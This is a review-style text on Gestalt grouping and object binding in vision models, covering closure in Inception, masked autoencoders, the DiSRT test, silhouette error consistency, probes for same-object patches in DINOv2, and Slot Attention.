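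### Closure without feedback

Kim and colleagues looked for closure inside Inception, a convolutional classifier without feedback. They used the three corners of a triangle with the middle of each side missing. In the aligned images the corners pointed towards one another, and in the disordered images each corner was rotated in place. Using the cosine similarity s between the network's late internal vectors, they calculated

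C = s(aligned, complete) − s(disordered, complete)

If the aligned corners have a similarity of 0.8 to a complete triangle and the disordered corners have a similarity of 0.6, C is 0.2. Inception's C was positive and increased as the visible part of each side grew from about 5% to 50%. Shared pixels could not explain this result, because the complete triangle always had a different orientation and position from the fragments.

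Kim and colleagues then varied the training and found that the same architecture showed no closure after training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. It showed a weak effect before any training and after training on photographs with random category labels. The architecture alone therefore contributes much less than training on natural images with meaningful labels. In a smaller comparison with equal classification performance, a convolutional network showed closure but a fully connected network, which lacks small local filters, did not.

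These findings are compatible with those of Baker and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. A network can give three aligned corners a vector similar to a triangle's without representing any contour in the gaps. Kim and colleagues argue that completion in people may also be functional, affecting high-level representations without adding the missing line to low-level ones. But their measure does not identify which features make the vectors similar, so it shows only that Inception is sensitive to the arrangement of the corners, not that it completes the triangle.

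Other tests have been less favourable. Arnold and Gröbner cite *Mixed evidence for gestalt grouping in deep neural networks* (Biscione and Bowers, 2023) for mixed results on proximity. Kim and colleagues tested closure in convolutional networks with a single measure, so their result may not extend to other rules. Results in this literature depend substantially on the choice of architecture, images and measure, according to *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

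Li, Lin and colleagues tested masked autoencoders, which lack algorithmic recurrence. These models reconstruct hidden patches, so their prediction of a missing contour is visible. The researchers hid one segment of a broken contour and rotated five distant segments while keeping the hidden segment's two neighbours fixed. In their examples, the reconstructed segment often became weaker or more diffuse. In a symmetrical pattern of dots, the reconstruction of a hidden dot moved when they moved its mirror image. The pixels around the hidden region stayed the same, so the model must have used distant parts of the image.

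They also measured what happens when local and global cues conflict. Suppose that a mask covers the place where a cross should have its fourth arm. Continuing the nearest edges gives a straight side, whereas making the whole shape symmetrical gives another arm. Li, Lin and colleagues measured the error of the reconstruction against both possibilities, averaged over 72 versions of the cross:

| Model | Error against straight side | Error against fourth arm |
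|---|---|---|
| Original masked autoencoder | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| After more natural images | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| After texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |

Texforms are altered photographs that keep some texture and coarse form but disrupt the arrangement of objects. Further training on them reversed the model's preference. On a second shape, a circle with lobes, the model's initial preference for the symmetrical completion was much weaker, and it almost vanished after further training on natural images. The model therefore does not apply one rule to every figure, but its use of global arrangement depends on training on images with coherent objects.

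Training on texforms also weakened Kanizsa completion. Li, Lin and colleagues scored the reconstructed edges with F1, which combines the share of the expected contour that the model drew with the share of its edges that were in the right place. The score was 0.516 after training on natural images and 0.263 after training on texforms. They trained one model per condition, and the spread they report is across test figures, so it does not measure how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

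The test also differs from the human illusion in that the experimenters masked the gaps between the discs, so the model had to guess what was there. People see a contour even though the blank gap is in full view. This makes the test closer to completing the hidden part of the book than to seeing an illusory edge, but it still shows that a network without recurrence can use the arrangement of distant parts to complete a contour.

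To locate the source of the completion, Li, Lin and colleagues ranked the 128 attention heads in one model's decoder, the part that produces the reconstruction. Disabling the top 32 raised the error on aligned contours from 0.056 to 0.081, almost the same as for misaligned contours with all heads working. Some of this may be general damage, since they had disabled a quarter of the heads. When they disabled heads one at a time, none of the 16 that mattered most for these contours were among the 16 that mattered most for the accuracy of Kanizsa edges. The model may therefore use different components for different kinds of completion. The encoder probably contributes too, since the outline-following heads that Tartaglini and Lepori found occur in encoders trained with a variety of objectives.

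### Training objectives and global arrangement

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared masked reconstruction with several other training objectives. They first examined selected attention heads in a masked autoencoder. They reduced the activation at each image position to the few directions in which activations varied most, then displayed the result as colours.

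In the Kanizsa triangle, the inside of the illusory shape had a different colour from its surroundings, but only when the discs were aligned. Along a dotted curve, the dots and the blank spaces between them had similar activations. Separate clusters of squares had different activations. Both the examples and the heads were chosen, so they illustrate patterns in the model but don't show how common those patterns are.

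Li, Wen and colleagues found the strongest direction of variation across 1,495 photographs without using labels, then compared it with human outlines. It separated most of the objects from their backgrounds. This figure-ground separation held for a convolutional network trained by masked reconstruction as well as for a transformer, so it does not depend on self-attention.

In drawings where either a convex or a concave region could be seen as the figure, the convex region had the activation typical of figures. Adding a margin around the drawing left this assignment unchanged in two examples and reversed it in a third. Li, Wen and colleagues consider this consistent with human perception. The reversal is informative because the regions did not change. In the photographs, however, texture and position may account for some of the separation.

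For a wider comparison, Li, Wen and colleagues created the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench (DiSRT). They start with a photograph and generate two distorted versions that keep its local patterns but change their arrangement. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations of a separate convolutional network have the same Gram matrix as for the original. For channels i and j, the matrix contains

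Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Aᵢ(p)Aⱼ(p)

where Aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The sum records which features occur together but not where, so exchanging two positions leaves it unchanged. A model then receives the original and the two distorted images. Its answer is the image whose final vector is least similar to the other two, and it is correct if that image is the original. Guessing would score about 33%.

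Li, Wen and colleagues ran the same test on 32 people, who saw the three images for 800 milliseconds. Most models trained on category labels scored lower than the people did. Masked autoencoders and CLIP models did much better, and some scored above people. DINOv2 also learns without labels but scored well below both groups, so training without labels is not enough to ensure a high score. Among models trained on labels, transformers did no better overall than convolutional networks.

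Fine-tuning on classification lowered the scores of both CLIP models and masked autoencoders. In one fine-tuned convolutional model, keeping only the strongest activations in some layers, roughly the top fifth to a third in each channel, raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6. The same kind of change raised another classifier's score from 62.1 to 88.1.

Scores for individual layers suggest a reason. In transformers trained on labels, scores reached almost 100% in early layers and then declined, while in masked autoencoders they stayed high throughout. Training to classify may therefore lead a network to discard the arrangement near its output, where only the category matters. Testing only a classifier's last layer could miss organisation in earlier ones.

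But a high DiSRT score does not ensure that a model identified the original by its arrangement. To save computing time, the researchers used images from 10 adjustment steps to approximate the result of 100. These images may contain traces of the starting noise, which a model could use to tell them from photographs. High scores in early layers are also consistent with this explanation. Even without such traces, a model could distinguish an intact photograph from a jumbled one without representing its objects separately. Li, Wen and colleagues call the ability that DiSRT measures a precondition for Gestalt grouping, and they describe their evidence for the link as correlational.

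### Texture and shape

The belief that networks neglect global shape owes much to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2019), which reported that convolutional classifiers relied strongly on local texture. In later tests, vision transformers did better than convolutional networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Li, Wen and colleagues argue that this is not enough to show sensitivity to global arrangement. A model could ignore a mug's texture and still recognise the mug from a small part of its outline.

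Silhouettes remove texture and internal detail. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 models, including commercial systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classify 80 silhouettes into 16 categories. Ten people in an earlier study averaged about 72% correct on the same images, and 34 of the models did better. The general claim that vision models cannot use overall shape is therefore out of date.

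Accuracy does not show whether a model finds the same silhouettes difficult as people do. Athreya and Malladi measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, agreement means that the model and a person are both right or both wrong about an image. If the model is right 90% of the time and the person 72%, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 67.6% of images. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.38. The average κ between pairs of people was 0.489.

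Only four of the 34 models that were more accurate than people reached the human value of κ, the measure of how consistent their errors were with people's. All four were commercial systems, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of the human value. SigLIP was more accurate than people but made rather different errors. CLIP was about as accurate as people and almost as consistent with them as they were with one another. Models can evidently recognise silhouettes without having difficulty with the same ones as people.

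The masked autoencoder matched people's most common answer on only 36% of silhouettes, compared with 78% for DINOv2. This reverses their order on DiSRT. One possible explanation is that Athreya and Malladi assigned each silhouette to the category whose average vector was closest to its own. A model could represent a silhouette's shape in detail without giving similar vectors to different silhouettes of the same category.

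Athreya and Malladi present silhouettes as a test of closure, but a filled silhouette has a complete outline, so it has no gaps to close. In their similarity test, people and language-producing models saw three coloured marks together and chose the odd one out, but encoders processed each mark as a separate image. The encoders' results therefore measure similarity between colours, not whether a model groups similar elements within one scene.

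### Long contours and crowded shapes

In the Pathfinder task, a network sees an image of several dashed curves and two marked points and must decide whether one curve connects the points. Small pieces of the image help little because the curves look alike up close. Linsley and colleagues (2018) used a recurrent network to handle such long-range relations, and Pang and colleagues cite their work as evidence that feedforward convolutional networks can perform poorly on tasks that involve them.

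Repeated processing suits this task, as it suits passing an owner's label along an edge, because a recurrent network can run for as many steps as the length of the curve requires. But recurrence may not be necessary, since Arnold and Gröbner cite later work in which vision models did recognise dashed curves.

Crowding provides evidence about grouping in displays of separate shapes. A vernier consists of two short vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. People can easily report the direction of the offset when the vernier appears alone, but a surrounding square makes this much harder. Adding more squares on either side makes the task easier, an effect called uncrowding, and replacing some of those squares with stars makes it hard again. Interference from the nearest lines cannot explain this, since the square around the vernier stays the same.

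*Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the effect with capsule networks. A capsule is a group of units that represents a shape together with properties such as its orientation. Lower capsules predict what higher capsules should represent, and the network repeatedly strengthens the connections whose predictions agree. If a triangle and a rectangle both fit the same tilted boat but imply different orientations for a house, this process favours the boat.

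Doerig and colleagues trained the networks on verniers alone and on groups of identical shapes, never on the two together. In the test, a single surrounding shape reduced accuracy on the vernier, and adding identical shapes restored it, an effect called uncrowding. Most rows of mixed shapes did not restore it, as in people. They then replaced the capsule layers with an ordinary feedforward layer, a layer with internal recurrent connections, or one that sent feedback to the layer below. None of these networks showed uncrowding, so recurrence alone was not enough to produce it.

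A second experiment tested whether the effect takes time. People saw a vernier between two lines or between two cuboids for 20 to 640 milliseconds. The edges closest to the vernier were the same in both displays. With longer viewing, performance improved much more for the cuboids than for the lines. When the researchers increased the number of routing rounds from one to eight, the capsule networks showed the same pattern. This supports the idea that repeated processing gradually separates the cuboids from the vernier.

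The capsule networks' advantage over the other architectures could come partly from storing different shapes separately. Doerig and colleagues read the vernier's offset from a capsule reserved for verniers, but in the other networks they had to read it from the entire last layer. The experiment with different numbers of routing rounds avoids this problem because the reserved capsule is present in every condition.

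Doerig and colleagues also taught the networks which shapes form groups, so the results do not show that a network would learn human-like groups from ordinary images. They could not train capsule networks on a large collection of photographs because routing required too much computation at the time.

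## Binding image patches into objects in vision transformers

Doerig and colleagues trained their capsule networks on which shapes form groups. Vision transformers get no such training, but they might learn to group patches anyway, because identifying which patches show a mug helps predict the rest of the image or its caption. Object binding means representing patches as parts of the same individual object. Researchers disagree about whether pretrained transformers do this or only represent that two patches are close together and show the same kind of thing.

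### Binding as a relation between patches

A transformer has no built-in unit for an object. If an image shows a mug and a book, and the mug covers 20 patches, the model has 20 separate embeddings for the mug. It can still record that they belong together by giving all 20 a shared feature that the book's patches lack. The choice of feature is arbitrary, because if every mug patch carried a 1 and every book patch a 2, swapping the numbers would leave the grouping unchanged. Only a comparison between patches reveals the grouping, so experimenters test for binding between pairs of patches. Self-attention also compares patches in pairs, and it is the only operation in a standard transformer through which one patch can affect another.

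Cognitive scientists have doubted that this is enough. Li and colleagues summarise their arguments: transformers lack a mechanism for grouping features flexibly, they lack the recurrence needed to refine a grouping step by step, and as purely connectionist models they cannot process symbols. These arguments all concern architecture, and Li and colleagues reply that a model could still learn to bind during training.

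The original DINO model of 2021 gave the first hint that this might happen. In its final layer, the CLS token, which summarises the image, attends heavily to the patches of prominent objects. A map of these attention weights roughly traces the objects, although DINO learned without labels. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, say that such maps contain explicit information about foreground objects and their parts.

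The maps are less precise than the best examples suggest. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports that they often highlight irrelevant regions and so locate objects poorly. Comparisons between patches, drawn from many layers, located objects better. Even a more precise map of the CLS token's attention would have only one value per patch. It could separate objects from background but would not show which of two highlighted patches belongs to the mug and which to the book.

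### Decoding "same object" from two embeddings

Li and colleagues therefore tried to decode IsSameObject, the relation between two patches on the same object, from the patches' embeddings x and y. They compared several probes, each of which corresponds to a hypothesis about how the model stores the answer:

| Probe | Probability of "same object" | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(w·x + w·y + b) | Each patch contributes separately |
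| Diagonal quadratic | σ(Σₖ wₖxₖyₖ + b) | Particular dimensions hold the answer |
| Quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b) | The answer is spread over many dimensions |
| Pointwise | Σ꜀ p꜀q꜀ | The model first labels each patch, then compares labels |

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The matrix W is symmetric, so the order of the patches does not matter. In the pointwise probe, p꜀ and q꜀ are the probabilities that a classifier assigns to label c for the two patches. One version of this probe uses category labels and another uses labels for individual objects.

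The linear probe is unlikely to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. For example, if each embedding is a single number, +1 on the mug and −1 on the book, then two mug patches add up to 2, two book patches add up to −2, and one of each adds up to 0. The probe's output can only rise or only fall as the sum increases, so it cannot be high at both 2 and −2 but low at 0. Multiplying the embeddings gives 1, 1 and −1, which separates the same-object pairs from the mixed pair.

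The quadratic probe also has the same form as self-attention. If the matrices W_Q and W_K turn embeddings into queries and keys, then, leaving aside constant terms, the score that determines how much patch i attends to patch j is

qᵢ·kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ

An attention head scores a pair of patches with the same formula as the quadratic probe, using W_QᵀW_K in place of W. If the probe can decode IsSameObject from one layer, a head in the next layer could compute much the same thing in one step and use it to direct its attention. This makes the probe a better guide than a large external network to what the model could use, although it does not show that any head has learned the right matrix.

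Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Each image was a 37-by-37 grid of patches, and each round of training used the pairs among 64 patches sampled from each image. In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. It did better than the diagonal probe, so the information is not confined to a few separate dimensions. It also did better than the pointwise category probe, which suggests that the model encodes more than each patch's category.

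The full quadratic probe's advantage over the pointwise object probe is less informative, because the pointwise probe had to sort the objects of every image into the same ten outputs. A model can bind patches without using the same labels from one image to the next.

### Results across training objectives

A probe that always answered "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. For each model, the table gives the quadratic probe's best accuracy and the depth at which it occurred, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last.

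| Model | Depth of best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% |
| Trained on category labels | 0.39 | 84.2% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | 0.13 | 76.3% |

The last three models are the same size as DINOv2-Large and have a similar architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that binding comes from particular training objectives rather than the transformer design itself. They suggest two plausible explanations, which the experiments do not test: DINO's student network has to recognise the same objects in different crops, and captions lead CLIP to treat the patches of "the red car" alike.

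The probes look better against the majority baseline than they do against a stricter one. According to the paper's appendix, a single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings scores 77.16%. DINOv2-Large is still 13 points above that, but the masked autoencoder is slightly below it.

The comparison between training objectives is also flawed. DINOv2 processed each image whole. To give CLIP patches of the same size, Li and colleagues enlarged the image and cut it into several crops, which CLIP processed separately. Two patches of one car could then fall into different crops, where neither could influence the other's embedding, and this would make binding harder to detect. Li and colleagues describe CLIP as an example of how they treated the other models, so part of DINOv2's lead over all of them may come from the procedure.

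Li and colleagues also found that the quadratic probe did better than simpler scores, including the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and the attention score of the next layer. They take this as evidence of structure beyond similarity. But the formulas in the appendix put a minus sign before the similarity, so more similar patches would get a lower probability of "same". The comparison stands if this is a misprint, but if the researchers ran the formulas as printed, the baselines were inverted.

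### Identical cars

A probe could score well on photographs by learning that two car patches usually belong to the same car. To test whether this was happening, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, and applied the probe to each layer of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, even across different objects. In middle layers, it increasingly linked each patch to the rest of its own car. In later layers, it grouped all the red cars together.

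A simpler image with two identical cars and a boat showed the same change. Before layer 12, the probe scored pairs of patches from different cars near 0, but by the last layer it scored many of them close to 1. The model was losing the distinction between the two cars, even though patches within each car had become easier to recognise as belonging together.

The model can distinguish identical patches on two cars only by their positions. If two patches have the same pixels and the same position vector, they have the same query, so they attend to other patches with the same weights and collect the same information in every layer. In line with this, a separate probe for the position of each patch became markedly less accurate at layer 21, near the top of the network. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses position to separate objects and later discards it to make room for information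 about categories.

They also placed four identical cars so that the patch grid divided each one in exactly the same way, then subtracted the first car's patch embeddings from the corresponding embeddings of the other three. The differences formed three well-separated clusters, one for each of the other cars. They interpret this as a compact code for individual objects, but a code for position alone could produce the same clusters. Every patch of the second car is displaced by the same amount and in the same direction from its counterpart on the first, so a model that represented position in a regular way would give nearly the same difference for all of that car's patches. The result shows that the middle layers can distinguish identical objects, but not that they hold a label for each car in addition to its location.

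### Shuffling the binding component

Li and colleagues also intervened to test whether the model uses this information. They assumed that each embedding h is the sum of a feature part f and a binding part b, and estimated b by multiplying h by the trained probe's matrix. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they randomly shuffled the binding parts among an image's patches. They then trained new linear classifiers to segment the image from the altered embeddings.

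Semantic segmentation assigns a category to each location, while instance segmentation also separates individual objects. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area.

| Binding parts shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
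| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

Instance segmentation lost about 20% of its score and semantic segmentation about 11%, as one would expect if the shuffled part helps to separate individual objects. The rise in the training loss is more relevant to whether the model uses that part, because it measures performance on the model's original task, without a new classifier. For simplicity, Li and colleagues left out two parts of DINOv2's full training loss and used the same trained network as both student and teacher.

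They also tried the opposite, replacing each patch's binding part with the average over its object. This raised instance segmentation to 37.02. But they used the true object outlines to compute the averages, which gave the classifier part of the answer.

The main gap is that the paper has no control comparing b with another component of the same size. Moving any large component of the embeddings between patches might damage segmentation. b may also contain information other than binding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the clean division into two parts is a simplification, and that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on downstream tasks.

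Their claim that IsSameObject "actively guides attention" has weaker support. In the image with two cars, they compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, so IsSameObject accounts for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. Because attention has many other functions, a strong correlation was unlikely. But a weak one could also arise if the scores and the weights both depended on something else, such as the distance between the patches.

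### Distance and category

Singal, an independent researcher, accepts that IsSameObject is decodable but questions what it represents. If the model represented whole objects, a probe should link two patches of a bus equally well whether they are adjacent or at opposite ends. In a 2026 preprint, he trained probes like those of Li and colleagues and plotted their average output for same-object patches against the distance d between them. The results fit the curve

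P = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

Here a is the size of the part that fades with distance, λ determines how quickly it fades, and c is the part that stays the same at any distance. For DINOv3 on COCO, another large set of labelled photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The fading part therefore halves every 3.8 patches. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart.

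Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% for objects covering 64 or more. Most of this gap comes from the distance between patches. Small and large objects had similar scores at a given separation, but large objects contain more pairs that are far apart. Occlusion had almost no effect once Singal compared objects of similar size.

Singal links the floor to object category. The probes were less likely to classify two patches correctly as lying on different objects if the objects belonged to the same class. The difference was 13.5 percentage points for DINOv2 and 12.5 for DINOv3, and it persisted among pairs with similar distances. The differences were smaller for a classifier that used only cosine similarity, at 4.8 and 6.0 points, so resemblance alone does not explain the confusion. Singal concludes that the signal consists of local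 coherence with a limited range and a weaker component that varies with category.

Singal's evidence is also consistent with the probes having learned to rely on distance and category even though the embeddings contained more information. He trained them on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs but did not match the pairs for distance, so training encouraged every probe to treat proximity as evidence that two patches belonged to the same object. He argues that the decline comes from the representation because three types of probe all show it, but all three were trained on pairs with this bias.

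The same applies to category. Two patches of one object always share a class, but patches of different objects often do not. A trained probe can learn to use this difference, while cosine similarity is not trained on the labels. The trained probe would therefore probably confuse objects of the same class more often than cosine similarity does.

The floor is also hard to interpret on its own, because the curves include only same-object pairs. A probability of 0.43 would be good evidence of binding if different-object pairs at that distance averaged 0.1, but no evidence if they also averaged 0.43. Singal relies more on the floor and the confusion within classes than on the decline, which he does not claim is surprising, since nearby patches have similar features anyway. The choice of training pairs could also affect both the floor and the confusion.

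### How people judge the same question

People also find distant parts of an object harder to group. Adeli and colleagues showed 72 students photographs with one dot at the centre and another about three or six degrees of visual angle away. The students kept their eyes on the central dot and pressed a button to say whether both dots were on the same object. Each of the 255 images had four versions, with the second dot near or far and on the same object or a different one. Distances were similar for "same" and "different" pairs, so the students could not work out the answer from distance alone.

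The students were right 90% of the time. They responded fastest when the dots were close together on one object, and more slowly when the dots were farther apart on it. When the dots lay on different objects, distance made little difference. Responses also tended to be slower when the image contained several objects of one category. Both of Singal's findings therefore have a counterpart in people, who do perceive whole objects, so a decline with distance does not by itself show that binding is merely local.

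Adeli and colleagues tested models on the task by training a small two-layer network to answer it from each model's embeddings at the two dots. They trained the network on about 30,000 pairs from other photographs and tested it on the students' 1,020 trials. Accuracy was 91.9% for DINOv3 and 89.0% for DINOv2, but only 72.2% and 70.6% for two transformers trained on category labels. Guessing would score 50%, so these figures are easier to interpret than those measured against a baseline of 72.6%. A convolutional network trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer reached 86.7%, so a network can acquire embeddings of this kind without self-attention.

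They then trained the same kind of small network to predict the students' response times. DINOv3's embeddings gave the best predictions. These reproduced the effect of distance within objects but were less accurate than the consistency of the human data would allow. Across nine models, the more similar a model's embeddings were within objects, the better they predicted human response times, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

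*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) came closer to modelling the process of grouping. In its model, attention starts at one patch and spreads to others with similar embeddings, so the number of steps could correspond to time. The model predicted response times better than models based on convolutional networks. The 2026 version has no such process and instead learned from human response times which embeddings go with slow responses. Its success shows that the embeddings contain information about difficulty, but not that DINOv3 itself has more difficulty with the pairs that people respond to slowly.

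In a further experiment, Adeli and colleagues continued training four label-trained networks on classification while also training them to match DINOv3's similarities between patch embeddings. Grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, and predictions of human response times also improved. The pattern of similarity between patches therefore seems to matter for human-like grouping.

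### Telling apart objects of one category

A fair test of Singal's account has to control for both distance and category. *Objects as Addresses* does this by comparing two patches on one zebra with two patches on different zebras, separated by the same distance in the same direction. A model that represented only proximity and category could not distinguish the pairs, so its AUC would be 0.5. The study trains no binding probe, and it chooses attention heads on one set of photographs and measures them on another.

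The similarity of whole embeddings in DINOv2 gave an AUC of only 0.565 on COCO, close to what Singal's account predicts. In the best attention head, direct attention between patches gave 0.738. Comparing the full attention patterns of two patches, which shows whether they attend to the same places, gave 0.818. Patches of the same zebra tend to attend to a common region of the image, called their "address" in the study.

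Visually different parts of an object can share an address. In photographs of several people, the researchers compared pairs of body parts, such as a head and a torso, from the same person with pairs from two different people. Addresses distinguished the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for whole embeddings, a difference that similar texture cannot explain.

Identical copies also had separate addresses. When the researchers moved one of two identical zebras, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.68 patches on average, while the other's moved by 0.98. This was in layer 10 of 12, whereas Li and colleagues found that DINOv2-Large had largely merged identical cars in its late layers. The different measures probably explain this better than the difference in model size. A head computes its queries and keys from the embeddings, so the information that separates the zebras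 must still be in them. In the same heads, the value vectors, which carry the content that other patches collect, distinguished categories best. The late embeddings may contain so much information about category that a general comparison misses what certain heads can pick out.

An address is a place in the image, but location alone is not enough for it to represent an object. When the researchers replaced the head's attention with a pattern that depended only on distance, the AUC of the addresses fell from 0.870 to 0.518 on a second set of photographs. Attention patterns taken from another image gave 0.523. The head must therefore use the contents of the current image to group locations.

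Pretrained transformers represent which individual object a patch belongs to, at least in some heads, and they appear to do so by linking the object's patches to a common place. This partly meets the requirements for both grouping and individuation. It also means that describing binding as local coherence plus category is too weak.

It falls short of a single object identity used throughout the network. Even in the full attention patterns, a different-object pair ranks above a same-object pair nearly a fifth of the time. The information is also concentrated in a few heads, and changing it in one of them has limited effects. On a scale where −1 means that a patch attends only to its own person and +1 that it attends only to another, the edit described earlier moved the altered head from −0.50 to +0.22, but moved two later heads only from −0.36 to −0.25 and from −0.28 to −0.24. These later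 heads may get the assignment from other heads or compute it again independently.

### The disagreement over masked autoencoders

If binding depends on the training objective, different tests should agree on which objectives produce it. They do not:

| Test | DINOv2 | MAE | CLIP | Category labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: patches in photographs, accuracy | 90.2% | 76.3% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
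| Tartaglini and Lepori: two identical blobs, accuracy | 98.7% | 99.0% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| Adeli and colleagues: two dots in photographs, accuracy | 89.0% | 80.7% | not tested | 72.2% |
| *Objects as Addresses*: same category, AUC of attention | 0.738 | 0.765 | 0.746 | 0.625 |

The first row covers large models and the others cover smaller ones. Singal also reports a very low AUC of 0.54 for a large masked autoencoder, but he examined only one of its layers.

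Tartaglini and Lepori used the same kind of quadratic probe as Li and colleagues, so the type of probe does not explain the contrast between the first two rows, but the images may. A masked autoencoder has to continue outlines and surfaces into hidden patches, which prepares it well to recognise a plain blob with an unbroken edge. A person in a photograph has many edges between the face, clothes and shoes, and information about what people look like helps to join these parts. DINOv2 may encode more of that information. The separate crops could also have lowered the masked autoencoder's score in the first row.

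The last row, which comes from photographs, is harder to reconcile with a lack of binding. The masked autoencoder separated individuals at least as well as DINOv2 did, although its full attention patterns, with an AUC of 0.770, did slightly less well than DINOv2's. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Li and colleagues drew: same-object information is difficult to decode from a masked autoencoder's embeddings of photographs, but the model has some of that information and its attention reflects it.

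Models trained on category labels have the opposite pattern. They do well when category information can help the probe and poorly when *Objects as Addresses* removes that advantage. Their second place in the first row may therefore come more from recognising kinds of objects than from separating individual ones.

### From patches to features

A model that groups patches may still fail to keep each object's features together. Huang and colleagues tested this by defining each object as a combination of features and using probes to recover information about which objects were present. In scenes with several objects, a probe recovered less than half of this information from the CLS token, while a probe that could attend to all the patch embeddings recovered nearly all of it.

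The CLS token result means that the summary of the desk photograph may include white, blue, mug and book without reliably encoding which colour goes with which object. The patch result is weaker evidence of organisation than it appears, because a probe with its own attention mechanism can do some of the binding itself.

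## Networks designed to represent objects separately

Unlike standard vision transformers, object-centric networks give each object its own vector, called a slot. In the desk photograph, the mug, the book and the desk would ideally each have a slot holding that object's colour, shape and position, so each colour would stay linked to the right shape.

### Slot Attention

Many of these networks use Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into a set of feature vectors, one for each position, and adds information about the position. The network also draws K starting slots at random from a single learned distribution. It computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each feature vector i, and a query qⱼ from each slot j. Slot j then receives this share of position i:

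aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ·qⱼ / √D) / Σₗ exp(kᵢ·qₗ / √D)

D is the length of the keys and queries, and the sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each position add up to 1 across slots. If one slot has a 0.9 share of a position on the mug, only 0.1 is left for the others. In a transformer's self-attention, the corresponding sum runs over the patches, so each query distributes its attention independently of the others. When Locatello and colleagues normalised over positions instead of slots, performance dropped significantly, because several slots could then attend fully to the same object.

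Each slot next takes the weighted mean of the values it has won, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep, updates the slot:

uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

After a further small network has adjusted the slots, they produce new queries and the next round begins. Training uses three rounds.

A slot's small initial preference for some patches can grow over the rounds. Suppose an image has two white patches with value 1 and one blue patch with value 0. Slot A starts with a score of 1 for each white patch, and all other scores are 0. Slot A then takes 0.73 of each white patch and half of the blue one, and slot B takes the rest. The weighted mean of the patch values is 0.75 for slot A and 0.52 for slot B. If the new queries reflect these means, slot A will match the white patches better in the next round and leave more of the blue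 patch to slot B.

This procedure has algorithmic recurrence, because every round applies the same weights to a changing state, and it is designed to represent each object separately. It therefore combines the two properties that Butlin and colleagues list as RPT-1 and RPT-2. But its recurrence is more limited than the recurrence in Lamme's theory. The rounds change the slots and leave the image features fixed, whereas feedback in the brain changes activity in the lower visual areas.

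Repeating the attention step helps separate objects. Locatello and colleagues found that a slot's attention often covered parts of several objects after the first round but only one object after the second. Extra rounds at test time improved the results further, especially in scenes with more objects than those used in training.

All slots share the same weights, and their starting values are sampled from the same distribution, so swapping two slots' starting values only swaps their results. No slot specialises in one type of object, unlike the capsule that Doerig and colleagues reserved for verniers. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to the object files of human vision, which can also hold any object.

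The training needs no object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask showing where that picture applies. It adjusts the masks to add up to 1 at every pixel, then combines the pictures. Training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original image. This rewards any division of the image that makes reconstruction easier, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the method itself does not distinguish objects from colours or regions.

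### Masking objects in turn and predicting new views

MONet (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) separates objects before encoding them. A recurrent attention network produces a set of masks that divide up the image. A second network processes the masked images one after another, compressing each into a short vector and reconstructing it from that vector. Training compares the weighted sum of the reconstructions with the original image. In the version that *Representation Matters* (2020) applies to robotics, six slots of 16 numbers each describe the whole scene. Processing objects in turn is one of the solutions to the binding problem described earlier.

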